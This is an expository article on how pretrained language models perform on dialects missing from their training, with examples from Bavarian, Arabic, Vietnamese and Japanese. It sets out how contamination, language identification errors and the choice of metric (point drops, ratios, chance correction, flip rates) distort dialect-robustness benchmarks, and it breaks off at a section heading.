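# How well pretrained language models handle dialects they were not trained on, and why benchmarks measure it poorly

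## Dialects, standard languages and pretrained models

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field of computing that deals with human language, including tasks such as translation and labelling grammar. For most NLP tasks, researchers now start from a pretrained language model, a neural network that they first train on a very large amount of raw text and then put to a particular use. Most of that text is in standard languages, the forms found in schoolbooks and newspapers. Millions of people speak a dialect at home, and many also write it in messages, online comments and a few Wikipedias. Models tend to do worse on dialect text than on standard text.

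How well do pretrained models handle dialects that were missing from their training, and how do they fail? How much can researchers learn about this from existing benchmarks, the shared test sets they use to compare models?

### Variety, standard and dialect

A variety is any form of a language that a group shares, such as the people of a region, a social class or a state. *Variation is the Norm* (Lutgen, Plum and colleagues, 2026) traces varieties to speakers adapting to one another. Two people who live together develop expressions of their own. People in one region talk more to each other than to outsiders, and in time their speech becomes a distinct regional dialect. If speakers across a whole state adjust toward one norm, that norm becomes a standard.

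A standard variety differs from other varieties more in its social position than in its grammar. It is used across regions, people regard it as the best form of the language, and its rules are set down in writing. Institutions also enforce it, which distinguishes a standard from other norms. In *Versteasch du mi?* (South Tyrolean for "Do you understand me?"), Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi (2026) take these criteria from earlier linguists. A dialect is any variety other than the standard, and it often has no agreed spelling.

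The border between a dialect and a language is partly political, and a language with official status and a standard spelling can give a model the same trouble as a dialect. Luxembourgish grew out of a Moselle-Franconian dialect, and linguists long counted it as a variety of German. A 1984 law established it as a language, and it is now the national language of Luxembourg, with an official orthography last updated in 2019. But schools hardly teach that orthography, so people spell Luxembourgish in many ways. When Lutgen and colleagues tested two BERT-type models on eight text-classification tasks, the results on freely spelled text differed widely from those on text close to the official norm.

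### Where varieties differ

More than ten million people in Germany, Austria and Italy speak Bavarian, which has no spelling system of its own. *MaiBaam*, a Bavarian treebank (a collection of sentences that people have annotated with their grammar) by Blaschke, Kovačić and colleagues, gives three ways of writing "I want to know how long you'll still take". Here they are word by word, beside Standard German.

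| English | Standard German | Bavarian, first version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Ich | I | I | I |
| would like | möchte | mecht | mechad | mecht |
| (gladly) | – | – | gern | gearn |
| to know | wissen | wissn | wissn | wissn |
| how | wie | wej | wia | wia |
| long | lange | lång | lang | long |
| you | du | das'sd | du | du |
| still | noch | nu | no | no |
| need | brauchst | brauchst | brauchst | brausch |

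The first and third versions each have one word spelled exactly as in the Standard German, and the second has two. Most of the differences come from pronunciation, since people without a fixed spelling write roughly what they say. They also spell words differently from one another, so "not" appears as *ned*, *net* or *niat*.

Word endings differ too. In *das'sd*, the ending for "you" attaches to the conjunction "that", and the pronoun *du* is dropped. Universal Dependencies, a project that annotates grammar across languages using one scheme, treats this as ordinary inflection in its *UD for Bavarian* guidelines, so *wennsd kimmsd*, "when you come", counts as two words with "you" marked on both. In syntax, Bavarian can form the present tense with "do", as in *i dua arwadn*, "I'm working", and can open a relative clause with *wo* where written German would have a pronoun. Vocabulary varies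 even within Bavarian. The South Tyrolean dialects, part of its southern branch, have words of their own because their speakers live in Italy.

Other dialects combine these features differently. The survey *Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language* (Joshi, Dabre and colleagues, 2024) describes Samvedi, a dialect of the Indian language Marathi that keeps the standard word order but shortens many words (*maza*, "my", becomes *maa*) and uses older ones. It also gives the English example "I might could help you with that", which people say in the southern United States and elsewhere. Every word in it is standard, but the combination "might could" is not. A model that copes with unusual spelling may still have trouble with unusual grammar, and vice versa.

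### How a pretrained model is made and used

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words before it. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "so long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". During pretraining, the model makes such predictions over billions of words of running text, much of it from the web. After a prediction, the training program compares it with the word that actually follows and adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make that word more probable next time. Nobody has to label the text. BERT, the 2018 Google model used in much of the older dialect research, instead predicts hidden words from the text on both sides.

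Language models usually predict units smaller than words, because no list of words is complete. The number of distinct words *V* in a text of *N* words grows roughly as *V* = *kN*^β, where *k* and β are constants that depend on the text. Jurafsky and Martin put β at around 0.5 or somewhat higher. With β at 0.5, a text a hundred times as long has about ten times as many distinct words. The smaller units, called subword tokens, come from a fixed list and can combine into any word.

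Byte-pair encoding is the most common way to build the list. It starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, until the list reaches its planned size. Frequent words therefore end up whole, while rare ones are split into pieces. Platzgummer and colleagues report that an English BERT model splits "tokenization" into *token* and *ization*, but splits the Irish word for it, *ionchomharthú*, into five fragments that cut across its meaningful parts. Unfamiliar dialect spellings tend to break up in the same way.

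Fine-tuning is one of two main ways to adapt a pretrained model to a particular task. Researchers continue training the model on labelled examples of the task, such as sentences in which people have marked every noun and verb, and this changes the model's weights again. Many dialects have no such examples, or only enough for a test. According to *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech* (2025), researchers commonly train on the closely related standard language instead. Testing the resulting model on the dialect is called zero-shot transfer because the model has had no labelled examples of the task in that dialect.

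The other way is prompting. The large language models (LLMs) behind today's chatbots have had further training on instructions and answers, so a user can ask one to label a sentence and it generates the labels as text, with no change to its weights. A prompt with a few worked examples is called few-shot, and one with none is called zero-shot. "Zero-shot" describes only the prompt. The model may still have seen labelled sentences in that dialect during training, which drew on the web, where many test sets are available.

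### Tags, trees and names

Much of the evidence on dialects comes from tasks that label words. Part-of-speech (POS) tagging gives each word a class, such as noun or verb. The Universal Dependencies scheme has 17 classes. The tagger has to use context because a word like "back" can belong to six classes in English. Dependency parsing links each word to the word it depends on and names the relation, such as subject or object. Named-entity recognition (NER) marks the names of people, places and organisations.

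One Bavarian sentence can illustrate all three. Blaschke and colleagues give *D' Lomma hod a rechd a sauwas Wossa*, "The Lammer (a river) has fairly clean water", with tags from the annotators and from the best automatic system they tried. The name labels in the last column were added here for illustration.

| Word | Literally | Annotators' tag | System's tag | Grammatical relation | Name label |
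|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D' | the | determiner | determiner | determiner of "Lammer" | O |
| Lomma | Lammer | proper noun | proper noun | subject of "has" | B-LOC |
| hod | has | verb | verb | root of the sentence | O |
| a | a | determiner | determiner | determiner of "water" | O |
| rechd | fairly | adverb | adverb | modifies "clean" | O |
| a | a | determiner | **noun** | determiner of "water" | O |
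| sauwas | clean | adjective | adjective | modifies "water" | O |
| Wossa | water | noun | noun | object of "has" | O |

The system wrongly tagged the second *a* as a noun, probably because Bavarian can repeat the article in such a phrase and Standard German does not. Tagging is usually scored by accuracy, the share of words tagged correctly, which here is seven out of eight, or 87.5%.

In a 2024 test on the whole Bavarian treebank, the best system reached 80.3% accuracy in part-of-speech tagging. The figure for parsing, where a word counts only if both its link to another word and the type of relation are right, was 65.8%. For standard text, Jurafsky and Martin cite tagging accuracies above 97% across 15 languages, and people do about as well as the machines on English. A program that gives every English word its most frequent tag, ignoring context, scores about 92%. The languages and tag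 sets differ, so these scores can't be compared precisely, but 80% is still poor for a tagger.

Accuracy works badly for names. In the usual scheme B marks the first word of a name, I any further word inside it and O everything outside, and most words are O. A program that labelled every word of the Lammer sentence O would also get seven out of eight, without finding the river. NER therefore has its own score, F1, which combines two shares. Precision (*P*) is the share of the names a system marks that are right, and recall (*R*) is the share of the true names that it finds:

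F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose a text contains ten names, and a system marks eight, six of them correctly. Precision is 6/8, or 0.75, recall is 6/10, or 0.6, and F1 is about 0.67. Only whole names count, so a system that marks "Jane" where the text has "Jane Villanueva" gets no credit for that name.

### Why standard text dominates

The imbalance between standard languages and dialects predates language models. Platzgummer and colleagues discuss the linguist Britta Schneider's argument that universal schooling and mass literacy produced the text language models depend on, a large body of writing uniform enough to model statistically. Dialects are mostly spoken. About 300,000 people use South Tyrolean dialects every day and also write them informally, but LLM training data contain very little of this writing.

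Filters may remove the dialect text that does reach the web. Developers sort web pages by language automatically, which works least well for small languages and varieties close to a larger one. Lutgen and colleagues found that sentences in the "Luxembourgish" parts of two widely used web collections, OSCAR and mC4, were often German, Dutch or French. Bavarian has an international language code under which catalogues can list it, but many varieties do not. Jurafsky and Martin note that filters for offensive content often flag harmless text in African American English.

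Annotated data also favours standard varieties. *A Catalog of Basque Dialectal Resources* (2026) describes spell-checkers, translation systems and language models that all aim mainly at Standard Basque. Joshi and colleagues point out that the English benchmarks behind most claims about language models consist mainly of Standard American English. A team that built a treebank for Algerian Arabic reported that finding annotators was difficult and expensive.

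Models do see some non-standard text. The Chinese model Qwen3, for example, was trained on 119 languages and dialects, according to its developers. But a dialect's inclusion in that count indicates little about how much text it contributed or how well the model handles it. In 2026, Platzgummer and colleagues wrote that evaluations of LLMs had still barely considered non-standard varieties.

Existing research covers dialects unevenly. Joshi and colleagues, who selected representative papers rather than counting them all, found far more work on Arabic dialects than on any others. Work on English dealt mostly with African American English, though studies of Indian and Singaporean English have begun to appear. Early studies mainly tried to identify a text's dialect, and later ones turned to tagging, translation and dialogue.

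Studies differ widely in how much harm they report. A fine-tuned model of the BERT family lost only 1.5 to 2% on a test of whether sentences were positive or negative when researchers used rules to convert the sentences into African American English. Commercial and research translation systems did drastically worse on dialects of German, Portuguese and Bengali. These results, from 2022 and 2023, differ in task, dialect and method, so it is unclear which of the three explains the gap. Joshi and colleagues also conclude that data for one dialect of a language cannot be assumed to work for another, citing the Aomori and Okinawan dialects of Japanese, whose speakers cannot understand each other.

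## What it means for a dialect to be unseen

Researchers often call a dialect "unseen" by a model, which can mean that any of four things was missing from the model's training. One can be missing while the others are present.

| What is missing | What that means | How researchers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | No sentences in the dialect came with answers for the task | Look at the fine-tuning data |
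| Text of the dialect | The pretraining corpus contains nothing written in it | Read the developers' list of languages, or search the corpus with a language identifier |
| Distinctive features | No text under any label has its typical spellings, words or constructions | Search the corpus for the features themselves |
| Test sentences | The corpus does not contain the sentences of the test | Search the corpus for matching sentences |

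Researchers who fine-tune a model know which labelled examples they gave it, but they may not know which dialects were in its pretraining corpus, which somebody else usually assembled. In *Does Manipulating Tokenization Aid Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, Blaschke, Schütze and Plank (2023) tested part-of-speech tagging on 18 non-standard varieties without fine-tuning on labelled examples from any of them. The pretraining text of mBERT, the multilingual version of BERT, included two of the 18: Low Saxon, from northern Germany and the eastern Netherlands, and Occitan, from southern France. The pretraining text of XLM-R, also multilingual, included none. Low Saxon was unseen in fine-tuning for both models, but unseen in pretraining only for XLM-R. It is also unclear from XLM-R's documentation which of the two written standards of Norwegian its training included.

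A corpus can also contain a dialect's features without containing the dialect. When Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched English pretraining corpora for African American English in *Data Caricatures*, some of the text their classifier returned was in Hawaiʻi Creole, which shares features with African American English. A sentence in one variety may also have nothing that distinguishes it from another variety. *CHALIS* (2026), a test set for language identification, includes *Je to obrovský problém* ("It is a huge problem"), which is correct in both Czech and Slovak. A Slovak test with many such sentences would partly measure how well a model handles Czech.

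Contamination is the presence of test items in training data. The Swiss German and Alsatian test sets that Blaschke and colleagues used both include parts of the Alemannic Wikipedia, so a model pretrained on that site has already processed some of the sentences, though without their tags. It is unclear how much this would help a tagger. The effect may be large for language identifiers, which are programs that name the language of a text. The identifier Franc was trained on translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) reports that Franc's average F1 was 95.9 on a test made from the same declaration and 61.3 on ordinary web text. The average for CLD2, an older identifier from Google, fell only from 81.7 to 79.3. The two tests cover different languages, so contamination may not explain all of Franc's drop.

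### Why exposure in pretraining is hard to check

For many large models, nobody outside the company can check whether the training data includes a given dialect. Deas and colleagues studied 12 open corpora but had no access to those used to train GPT-4o and Llama 3.

Open corpora are too large to read, so researchers sort them with language identifiers. A typical identifier adds up numerical representations of a text's words and short letter sequences, then scores each label on a fixed list. If a variety isn't on the list, its text tends to get the label of a neighbouring variety. *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened in HPLT 3.0, one of the two largest multilingual pretraining collections. Its identifier had a label for Serbian only in Cyrillic script, although many people also write Serbian in Latin script. Annotators checked the "Bosnian" part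 by hand and found that half of it was Serbian in Latin script. The identifier also had no label for Francoprovençal, a Romance language of the western Alps, and labelled it as Ligurian. Benchmarks contain mislabelled text too. In one, four of seven "Occitan" translations were in Francoprovençal.

Fedorova and colleagues built a new version of the identifier that merges eight Arabic dialects into one label, because the old version kept confusing them. This reduces errors, but the labels no longer show whether a corpus contains any Egyptian Arabic. They also added a label for non-language material, such as computer code. In a test on parliamentary debates, the identifier often gave that label to highly colloquial speeches with long run-on sentences, so a developer who discards everything under it would lose some real speech too. Finer sorting is possible when someone builds a classifier for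 it. Most identifiers ignore Romansh, which about 40,000 people in Switzerland speak, or treat it as one language. *Robust Language Identification for Romansh Varieties* (2026) presents a classifier that tells its six varieties apart with 97% accuracy on text similar to its training data.

The rarer a dialect is, the larger the share of false matches among the pages an identifier returns. Suppose 100 of ten million web pages are in a dialect, and an identifier finds all of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand other pages. It will return about 10,100 pages, of which 1% are in the dialect. Real cases can be nearly this bad. Fedorova and colleagues cite a 2020 study of an identifier with a median F1 of 98% on benchmark data. When people checked the collections it had gathered from the web, the median share of text in the right language was 5%. More recent identifiers still perform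 poorly on web text. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues had speakers label web text in 109 languages and then ran eight identifiers on it. Most had F1 scores in the 60s, even when scored only on the languages they cover.

Deas and colleagues estimated that between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in general-purpose English corpora are in African American English. In C4, a widely used web corpus, 0.07% still came to 280,604 documents. But these counts came from a classifier, and when three speakers of African American English checked a sample from C4, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts, even where the classifier was most confident. Many of the remaining texts were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

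About 12% of the documents in C4 that the classifier flagged as African American English shared a run of eight tokens with hip hop lyrics. Others were forum posts, or posts by companies imitating the dialect. The annotators thought 51% of the texts with features of the dialect were probably not by a native speaker. The training data of a model trained on C4 therefore includes African American English, but in a form that may differ a good deal from how people use it in conversation.

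### Stray text in supposedly monolingual corpora

If language identifiers let mislabeled text into a corpus, models may learn varieties their developers never meant to include. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) tested this with six "English" corpora in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*. They ran an identifier over the lines of each corpus, using a sample for the largest, and estimated that each held between 300,000 and 406 million tokens of other languages. They then tested English models on part-of-speech tagging in dozens of languages.

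RoBERTa, an English model similar to BERT, tended to be more accurate in languages that had more text accidentally included in its pretraining corpus. The rank correlation was 0.51 after fine-tuning, and as high as 0.67 when the researchers left the model's weights unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top. Accuracy correlated less strongly with a language's similarity to English. The correlation with the amount of text was weaker for BERT and weakest for T5, another English model, perhaps because both replace many unfamiliar characters with a placeholder. Blevins and Zettlemoyer concluded that such transfer isn't really zero-shot, since the models had prior exposure to the languages. Their evidence is correlational, because they did not test the effect directly by retraining a model without the stray text.

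The study looked at BERT-era models and at separate languages rather than dialects. Still, a dialect should go undetected more easily than a foreign language because it looks more like the standard. The identifier also made errors in the other direction, marking "Dere's buzzards circlin ova dem trees", a line from a collection of books, as not English. Corpora in other languages are mixed too. *Continual Learning Under Language Shift* (2023) reports that an identifier classed about 3% of the examples in a Norwegian corpus as English, and about 0.1% of those in an Icelandic corpus each as Danish and Norwegian.

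### Dialects and sentences that are only partly new

Some dialects lie between two others. The Finnish data of Blaschke and colleagues include a transition area between the south-western dialects and those of Tavastia, further inland. If a model were pretrained on text from both neighbours but none from the transition area, the transitional dialect would be unseen, yet most of its features might be familiar. No model in the study was pretrained on such a corpus, but all three models' tagging scores for the transition area fell between those for its neighbours, as one would expect if difficulty changes gradually from place to place.

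Spelling can make the same word familiar or new to a model. Shaban and Habash (2025) note in *The Arabic Generality Score* that a single word in an Arabic dialect may appear in more than 25 spellings. The word for "heart" is *qalb* in Modern Standard Arabic, and people in Beirut pronounce it with a glottal stop in place of the *q*. Some of them spell it as they say it, while others keep the *q* and so write the standard word, which any Arabic corpus contains many times. Transcribers face the same choice. The Norwegian dialect recordings in Blaschke and colleagues' study exist in both a dialect transcription and standard spelling, so how unfamiliar the text is to a model depends on which version a researcher uses.

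The most awkward case is a sentence that belongs to several dialects at once. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) points out that for very short texts or closely related varieties, the text alone is often not enough to choose a single correct label. Keleg, Goldwater and Magdy (2025), in *Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP*, measured how common this is in Arabic. They used tweets from 14 countries, which the organisers of *NADI 2024* (2024), a dialect identification competition, had collected and partly annotated. They added annotations so that three people from each of 11 countries had judged every tweet. Each person decided whether a speaker of any dialect of their country could have written the tweet, even if they would not put it that way themselves. The majority vote among the three determined the answer for each country.

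After removing tweets in Modern Standard Arabic and those not accepted as valid in any country, Keleg and colleagues had 978 left. They grouped the countries into five regions and counted a tweet as valid in a region if it was accepted in at least one country there. On this count, 56% were valid in more than one region, and 116, about 12%, were valid in all five. Only 11 tweets were valid in Yemen and nowhere else.

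Longer tweets also overlapped, since a tweet's length correlated only weakly with the number of countries where it was valid (−0.28). The correlation was stronger for how far annotators thought a tweet departed from Modern Standard Arabic (−0.52), so strongly dialectal tweets tended to be valid in fewer countries. Words thought to be typical of a dialect were less reliable than researchers had assumed. Sixty tweets contained a word from a published list of Egyptian expressions, but only 36 of these were valid in Egypt, and only 21 were valid there and in none of the other countries.

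The 56% figure depends on the method. Accepting a tweet for a whole region based on one country raises the overlap, while leaving out half of the Arab countries probably lowers it. Writing also hides differences in pronunciation. But the overlap is large enough to be a problem for the usual practice of giving each sentence one dialect label, which at least 28 Arabic datasets follow. If a tweet from Syria would also be normal in Jordan, a system that labels it "Jordanian" is marked wrong for a correct answer. Single labels also make it hard to hold a dialect out of training, because removing every sentence labelled "Egyptian" may leave in many that an Egyptian could have written.

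One solution is to give each sentence several labels, as Keleg and colleagues recommend. Shaban and Habash's Arabic Generality Score is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how widely people use a word or sentence. If speakers have already judged a sentence's validity in each dialect, its score is the share of dialects in which it is valid. A sentence valid in one of 11 dialects scores 0.09, and a sentence valid in three scores 0.27.

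Words without such judgements need an estimate. Shaban and Habash take a set of travel phrases that exists in Modern Standard Arabic and 25 city dialects, and automatically match words with the same meaning. For each dialect they find the closest counterpart to the word and measure how different its spelling is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Letters that probably go back to the same original sound, like the two ways of writing the *q* in "heart", add little to this distance. If *δ* is the distance for one dialect, the score of word *w* is

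AGS(*w*) = the average, over all dialects, of 1 / (1 + e^(−20(0.5 − *δ*)))

The formula turns each distance into a value close to 1 or 0. A distance of 0.2 becomes 0.998, and 0.8 becomes 0.002. A word with close counterparts (0.2) in three dialects and distant ones (0.8) in two others would score about 0.60.

They then fine-tuned a BERT-type model to predict a word's score from its context. One local word is enough to mark a whole sentence as local, so they scored each sentence by taking the harmonic mean of only its lowest-scoring words. In a tweet that was valid in one country out of 11, the words for "suffocating" and "tolerating" scored lowest, at 0.23 and 0.14, which gave the tweet a score of 0.17. The true value was 0.09. Over 1,000 of the *NADI 2024* tweets, the typical error (root mean square) was 0.27, against 0.29 to 0.30 for three simpler methods. An error of 0.27 is equivalent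 to three dialects out of 11, which is too large to determine where any one sentence belongs. The score might still help researchers choose test sentences that are likely to be distinctive.

### Does the word still mean anything?

Sceptics can argue that no dialect is unseen by models trained on much of the web. If a dialect has enough writers to make a test set possible, some of them have probably posted online. Blevins and Zettlemoyer doubted that anyone could train a truly monolingual model at scale. In *Evaluating Large Language Models along Dimensions of Language Variation*, Bafna, Murray and Yarowsky (2024) similarly point out that a model's training data may have included text in a related language or dialect, or the test data for it.

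The objection holds against "unseen" as a yes-or-no claim about the pretraining of a large model with an undisclosed corpus. But exposure can range from a few forum posts to 280,000 documents, and the RoBERTa results suggest that the amount matters. Researchers can estimate the amount in open corpora, provided that speakers check a sample of what the classifier finds. They can also rule out contamination without seeing the corpus by writing new test sentences after a model's training has ended, although this doesn't show how much other text in the dialect the model was trained on.

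Another approach is to compare models with different documented exposure. Without any special treatment of the training data, mBERT, which had Low Saxon and Occitan in its pretraining text, tagged them about ten percentage points more accurately than XLM-R, which did not. The two models were almost level on Picard, a variety of northern France that neither had in pretraining. Exposure may not explain the gap, though, because mBERT was also 12 points ahead on Alsatian, which neither model had in pretraining. The models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the cause. Bafna and colleagues avoid this problem by generating artificial languages, whose distance from a known language they can set.

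## How robustness to dialect is turned into a number

Researchers usually call a model robust to a dialect if it does about as well on the dialect as on the standard variety. They express the difference in several ways, and the same result can look mild or severe depending on which one they use.

In *Multi-VALUE*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT to answer questions in a conversation about a passage. They tested it on the same questions rewritten by rules into synthetic Singapore English. BERT's F1, which here measures how much the words in its answers overlap with those in the correct answers, fell from 77.2 to 61.5. In the table, *S* is the score on the standard variety, *D* the score on the dialect and *c* the score from guessing.

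| Measure | Formula | BERT's result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in points | *S* − *D* | 15.7 |
| Relative gap | (*S* − *D*) / *S* | 20.3% |
| Ratio | *D* / *S* | 0.80 |
| Gap corrected for guessing | (*S* − *D*) / (*S* − *c*) | 20.3%, if *c* is 0 |
| Harmful-flip rate | items right in the standard but wrong in the dialect / all items | needs the answer to every item |

The ratio is one minus the relative gap, so the two carry the same information. Guessing adds little to scores in this task, because a random stretch of the passage would share few words with the right answer.

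Ziems and colleagues report the loss as 25.4%, which is none of these figures. It matches the drop divided by the dialect score (15.7 / 61.5 = 25.5%), with rounding explaining the small difference. The other question-answering results fit the same pattern. RoBERTa fell from 81.8 to 68.8, and the reported loss of 18.9% is 13.0 / 68.8. Dividing by the standard score would give 15.9%.

The tables for the other two tasks divide the drop by the standard score. BART, which turned questions into database queries, fell from 49.3 to 41.9, a drop printed as 15.0% (7.4 / 49.3). A translation system's score for English into German fell from 39.6 to 22.3, printed as 43.6%. The method used for BERT, which divides by the dialect score, would have given 77.6%. The choice of divisor barely matters for small gaps, but when a score halves, the drop is 50% of the standard score and 100% of the dialect score.

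The inconsistency could have undermined the paper's conclusion that dialect gaps are as large in writing database queries as in answering questions. The conclusion roughly holds when every loss is calculated as a percentage of the score on standard English. On Indian English, the two question-answering models lose 7.0% and 8.3%, and the four query-writing models lose between 9.9% and 17.8%. On Singapore English, the question-answering models lose somewhat more than the query-writing models (15.9% and 20.3%, against 11.2% to 15.3%). Readers can check this because the paper gives the scores as well as the percentages.

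Percent signs can also confuse readers, because they are used for both percentage points and relative changes. In *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?*, Tran, Chau and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, all well behind the best of 2026, on items that speakers had rewritten in six regional dialects. They report that dialect lowers performance by an average of 2.82%, by which they mean 2.82 points. The average standard score was about 62, so the relative drop is 4.5%.

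A gap also depends on which variety counts as the standard. *DIALECTBENCH* (Faisal, Ahia and colleagues, 2024) collects test sets for 281 varieties, groups them into clusters of related varieties, and uses the relative gap. For part-of-speech taggers fine-tuned only on English, the average gap was 27.4% when measured against English, but 6.7% when measured against the best-resourced variety in each cluster, such as Standard German for Swiss German. Most of the larger gap therefore comes from moving from English to another language.

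### Guessing and small denominators

One of the Vietnamese tasks is natural language inference, in which a model decides how a second sentence relates to a first. Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized open model, got 64% right in standard Vietnamese and 59% in the southern dialect. The drop is five points, or 7.8% of the standard score.

Inference tests normally have three possible answers: the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. If this test also has three, guessing would score about 33.3%, and only 30.7 of the model's 64 points are above chance. A five-point drop is then a loss of 16.3%, about twice the uncorrected figure. Bafna and colleagues correct for guessing in this way, setting chance at 33.33 for a three-way inference test, 50 for a choice between two story endings, and 0 for translation. With this correction, a model that falls to chance has lost 100%. Without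 it, a fall from 64 to 33.3 would be a loss of only 48%, although the model could no longer do the task.

The smallest model in the Vietnamese study, Qwen2.5-0.5B, scored exactly 33.0 on standard Vietnamese and on all six dialects. Its drop is zero and its ratio is 1, so it looks perfectly robust. It was probably guessing, perhaps by giving the same answer every time. Correcting for chance doesn't help here, because the model had no skill on standard Vietnamese that it could lose on the dialects. Vistral-7B, a model adapted to Vietnamese, scored below chance, with 19 on standard Vietnamese and 17 on the southern dialect. The chance-corrected formula then divides by a negative number and turns the loss into a gain of 14%. Bafna and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving out three multiple-choice tests on which their models scored near or below chance in many languages.

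Any measure that divides by the standard score becomes unstable when that score is low. In named-entity recognition tests, Faisal and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT on Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language of eastern Germany, and used neighbouring Lower Sorbian as the reference. The model's F1 was 38.20 on Upper Sorbian and 3.03 on Lower Sorbian. Dividing the difference by 3.03 gave a gap of −1162.7%.

This one value pulled the average over all clusters down to −28.6%, which would mean that dialects scored over a quarter higher than their standard varieties on average. There were at most 27 clusters, so the average gap without Sorbian would have been at least +15%. The low reference score probably reflects a failed training run more than anything about Lower Sorbian, because mBERT scored 71.04 on the same test after fine-tuning on English.

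### Answers that change

Totals can hide a good deal of movement in both directions. On a test that marks each item right or wrong, and with all figures as shares of the same items,

*S* − *D* = harmful flips − helpful flips

where a helpful flip is an item that the model gets wrong in the standard and right in the dialect. A fall from 64 to 59 on 100 items could mean that five right answers turned wrong. It could also mean that 20 turned wrong and 15 wrong ones turned right. The second model is much less predictable for someone who writes in the dialect, although its gap is the same.

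Tran and colleagues found an average harmful-flip rate of 6.54% and an average score drop of 3.9 points for the four central Vietnamese dialects. The difference suggests that a fair number of answers improved in dialect, though the two figures aren't fully comparable because one of the four tasks gives partial credit in the score but not in the flip count. The researchers also measured whether a model became less confident in dialect on items it got right in both versions, which can show a weakness before any answer changes.

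A weak model has a low flip rate because it gets few items right in the standard to begin with. Dividing by those items, instead of by all items, would correct for this. Guessing also distorts the rate. A model that always gives the same answer never flips, while one that picks at random among three answers each time goes from right to wrong on 1/3 × 2/3 of the items, or about 22%, even though its expected accuracy is the same in the standard and the dialect. Models also sometimes change their answers when a sentence is reworded, so researchers would need to compare dialect flips with flips on paraphrases in the standard to find out how many are due to dialect.

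### The ratio and what it leaves out

In *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models*, Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026) had models translate 20 Japanese dialects into English, from text and from recordings, and compared the results with translations of the same sentences in standard Japanese. They define robustness as *D* / *S*, a model's score on dialect divided by its score on standard Japanese. They object to measuring the drop in points because it depends on how good the model was to begin with. A ten-point drop is a ninth of the score for a model that starts at 90, but half the score for one that starts at 20.

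The ratio has a weakness in the same place. The models' translation scores from recordings of one half of the dialects were as follows.

| Model | Standard | Dialect | Drop | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.297 | 0.190 | 0.107 | 0.640 |
| LLMJP | 0.204 | 0.159 | 0.045 | 0.779 |

LLMJP, a model built for Japanese, is more robust than Llama by either measure, but Llama would give a dialect speaker better translations. LLMJP's score drops less mainly because it was lower on standard Japanese to begin with. Mizumoto and colleagues acknowledge that a low standard score inflates the ratio. Some of their ratios for individual dialects were well above 1, which they attribute to a difference in the recordings. People read the dialect sentences aloud, while a speech synthesiser produced the standard ones.

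A ratio also needs a scale on which zero means no success. The scores in the table are BLEU, which counts the words and short word sequences that a translation shares with a reference. The study also used BLEURT, in which a trained model estimates how close two sentences are in meaning. For Llama's translations of written text from the other half of the dialects, the ratio was 0.839 by BLEU (0.230 / 0.274) and 0.948 by BLEURT (0.678 / 0.715), a loss of 16% by BLEU but only 5% by BLEURT. One probable reason is that poor translations still get a BLEURT score well above zero, which keeps the ratio close to 1, as happens on a multiple-choice test that isn't corrected for guessing. Ratios from different metrics are therefore not comparable.

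However the gap is calculated, readers also need to see the dialect score itself. In the Vietnamese study, GPT-4o and Vistral-7B look similarly robust because they lost about 1.0 and 1.5 points on average, but GPT-4o started from 77.8 and Vistral-7B from 51.3.

### Summing up many varieties

A study of several dialects usually ends with one figure for all of them, and this too can be computed in several ways. Faisal and colleagues report four summaries for each cluster. For part-of-speech tagging in a cluster that consists of Finnish, Estonian and six Finnish dialects, they are:

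| Summary | F1 | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 75.4 | Each variety counts equally |
| Average weighted by speakers | 97.7 | Varieties with more speakers count for more |
| Worst variety | 61.7 | The dialects of the south-western transition area |
| Standard deviation | 13.9 | How far scores typically lie from the average |

The weighted average is almost the same as the score on standard Finnish, 97.8, so the dialects must have almost no weight in it. Someone who saw only this average would conclude that taggers work nearly perfectly for this population, although all six dialects scored 70 or below. Weighting by speakers makes sense only with good counts of who uses each dialect, but many people use both a dialect and the standard.

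Differences in training data also contribute to the spread in this cluster, because the summaries take the best score for each variety under any kind of training. The taggers for Finnish and Estonian were trained on labelled examples in those languages, while those for the dialects had only English examples. With English examples alone, the best score on standard Finnish was 86.2, so the extra training data accounts for about a third of the 36-point gap between Finnish and the worst dialect.

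Reporting the score for the worst variety shows when a model fails one group despite a good average, but the result then depends on a single test. The benchmark's lowest score for named-entity recognition is 0.0, for Jamaican Creole, and the results table lists 0 test examples for it. Including that score lowers the unweighted average for the English cluster from 76.4 to 57.3. That average also gives Old English, which nobody has spoken for centuries, as much weight as modern English.

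The measured drop also depends on whether the average includes the standard variety. In Ziems and colleagues' table, BERT's average of 71.9 includes standard American English and five dialects. The five dialects alone average 70.9, so the mean drop from the standard is 6.3 points, rather than the 5.3 calculated from the table's average.

Even a correctly computed average may not describe any of the dialects. On the Vietnamese emotion-recognition test, the models lost 2.1 points on average. They lost about six points on each of two north-central dialects, but stayed within a point of their scores on standard Vietnamese on the other four.

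The figure after a "±" sign sometimes shows how much a result varies between training runs rather than between dialects. *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (2026), a study of training methods for unseen dialects, averages over the dialects within each of three training runs, then takes the standard deviation of those three averages. A model that did very well on half the dialects and very badly on the other half could still have a standard deviation close to zero.

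### When the model has to write in dialect

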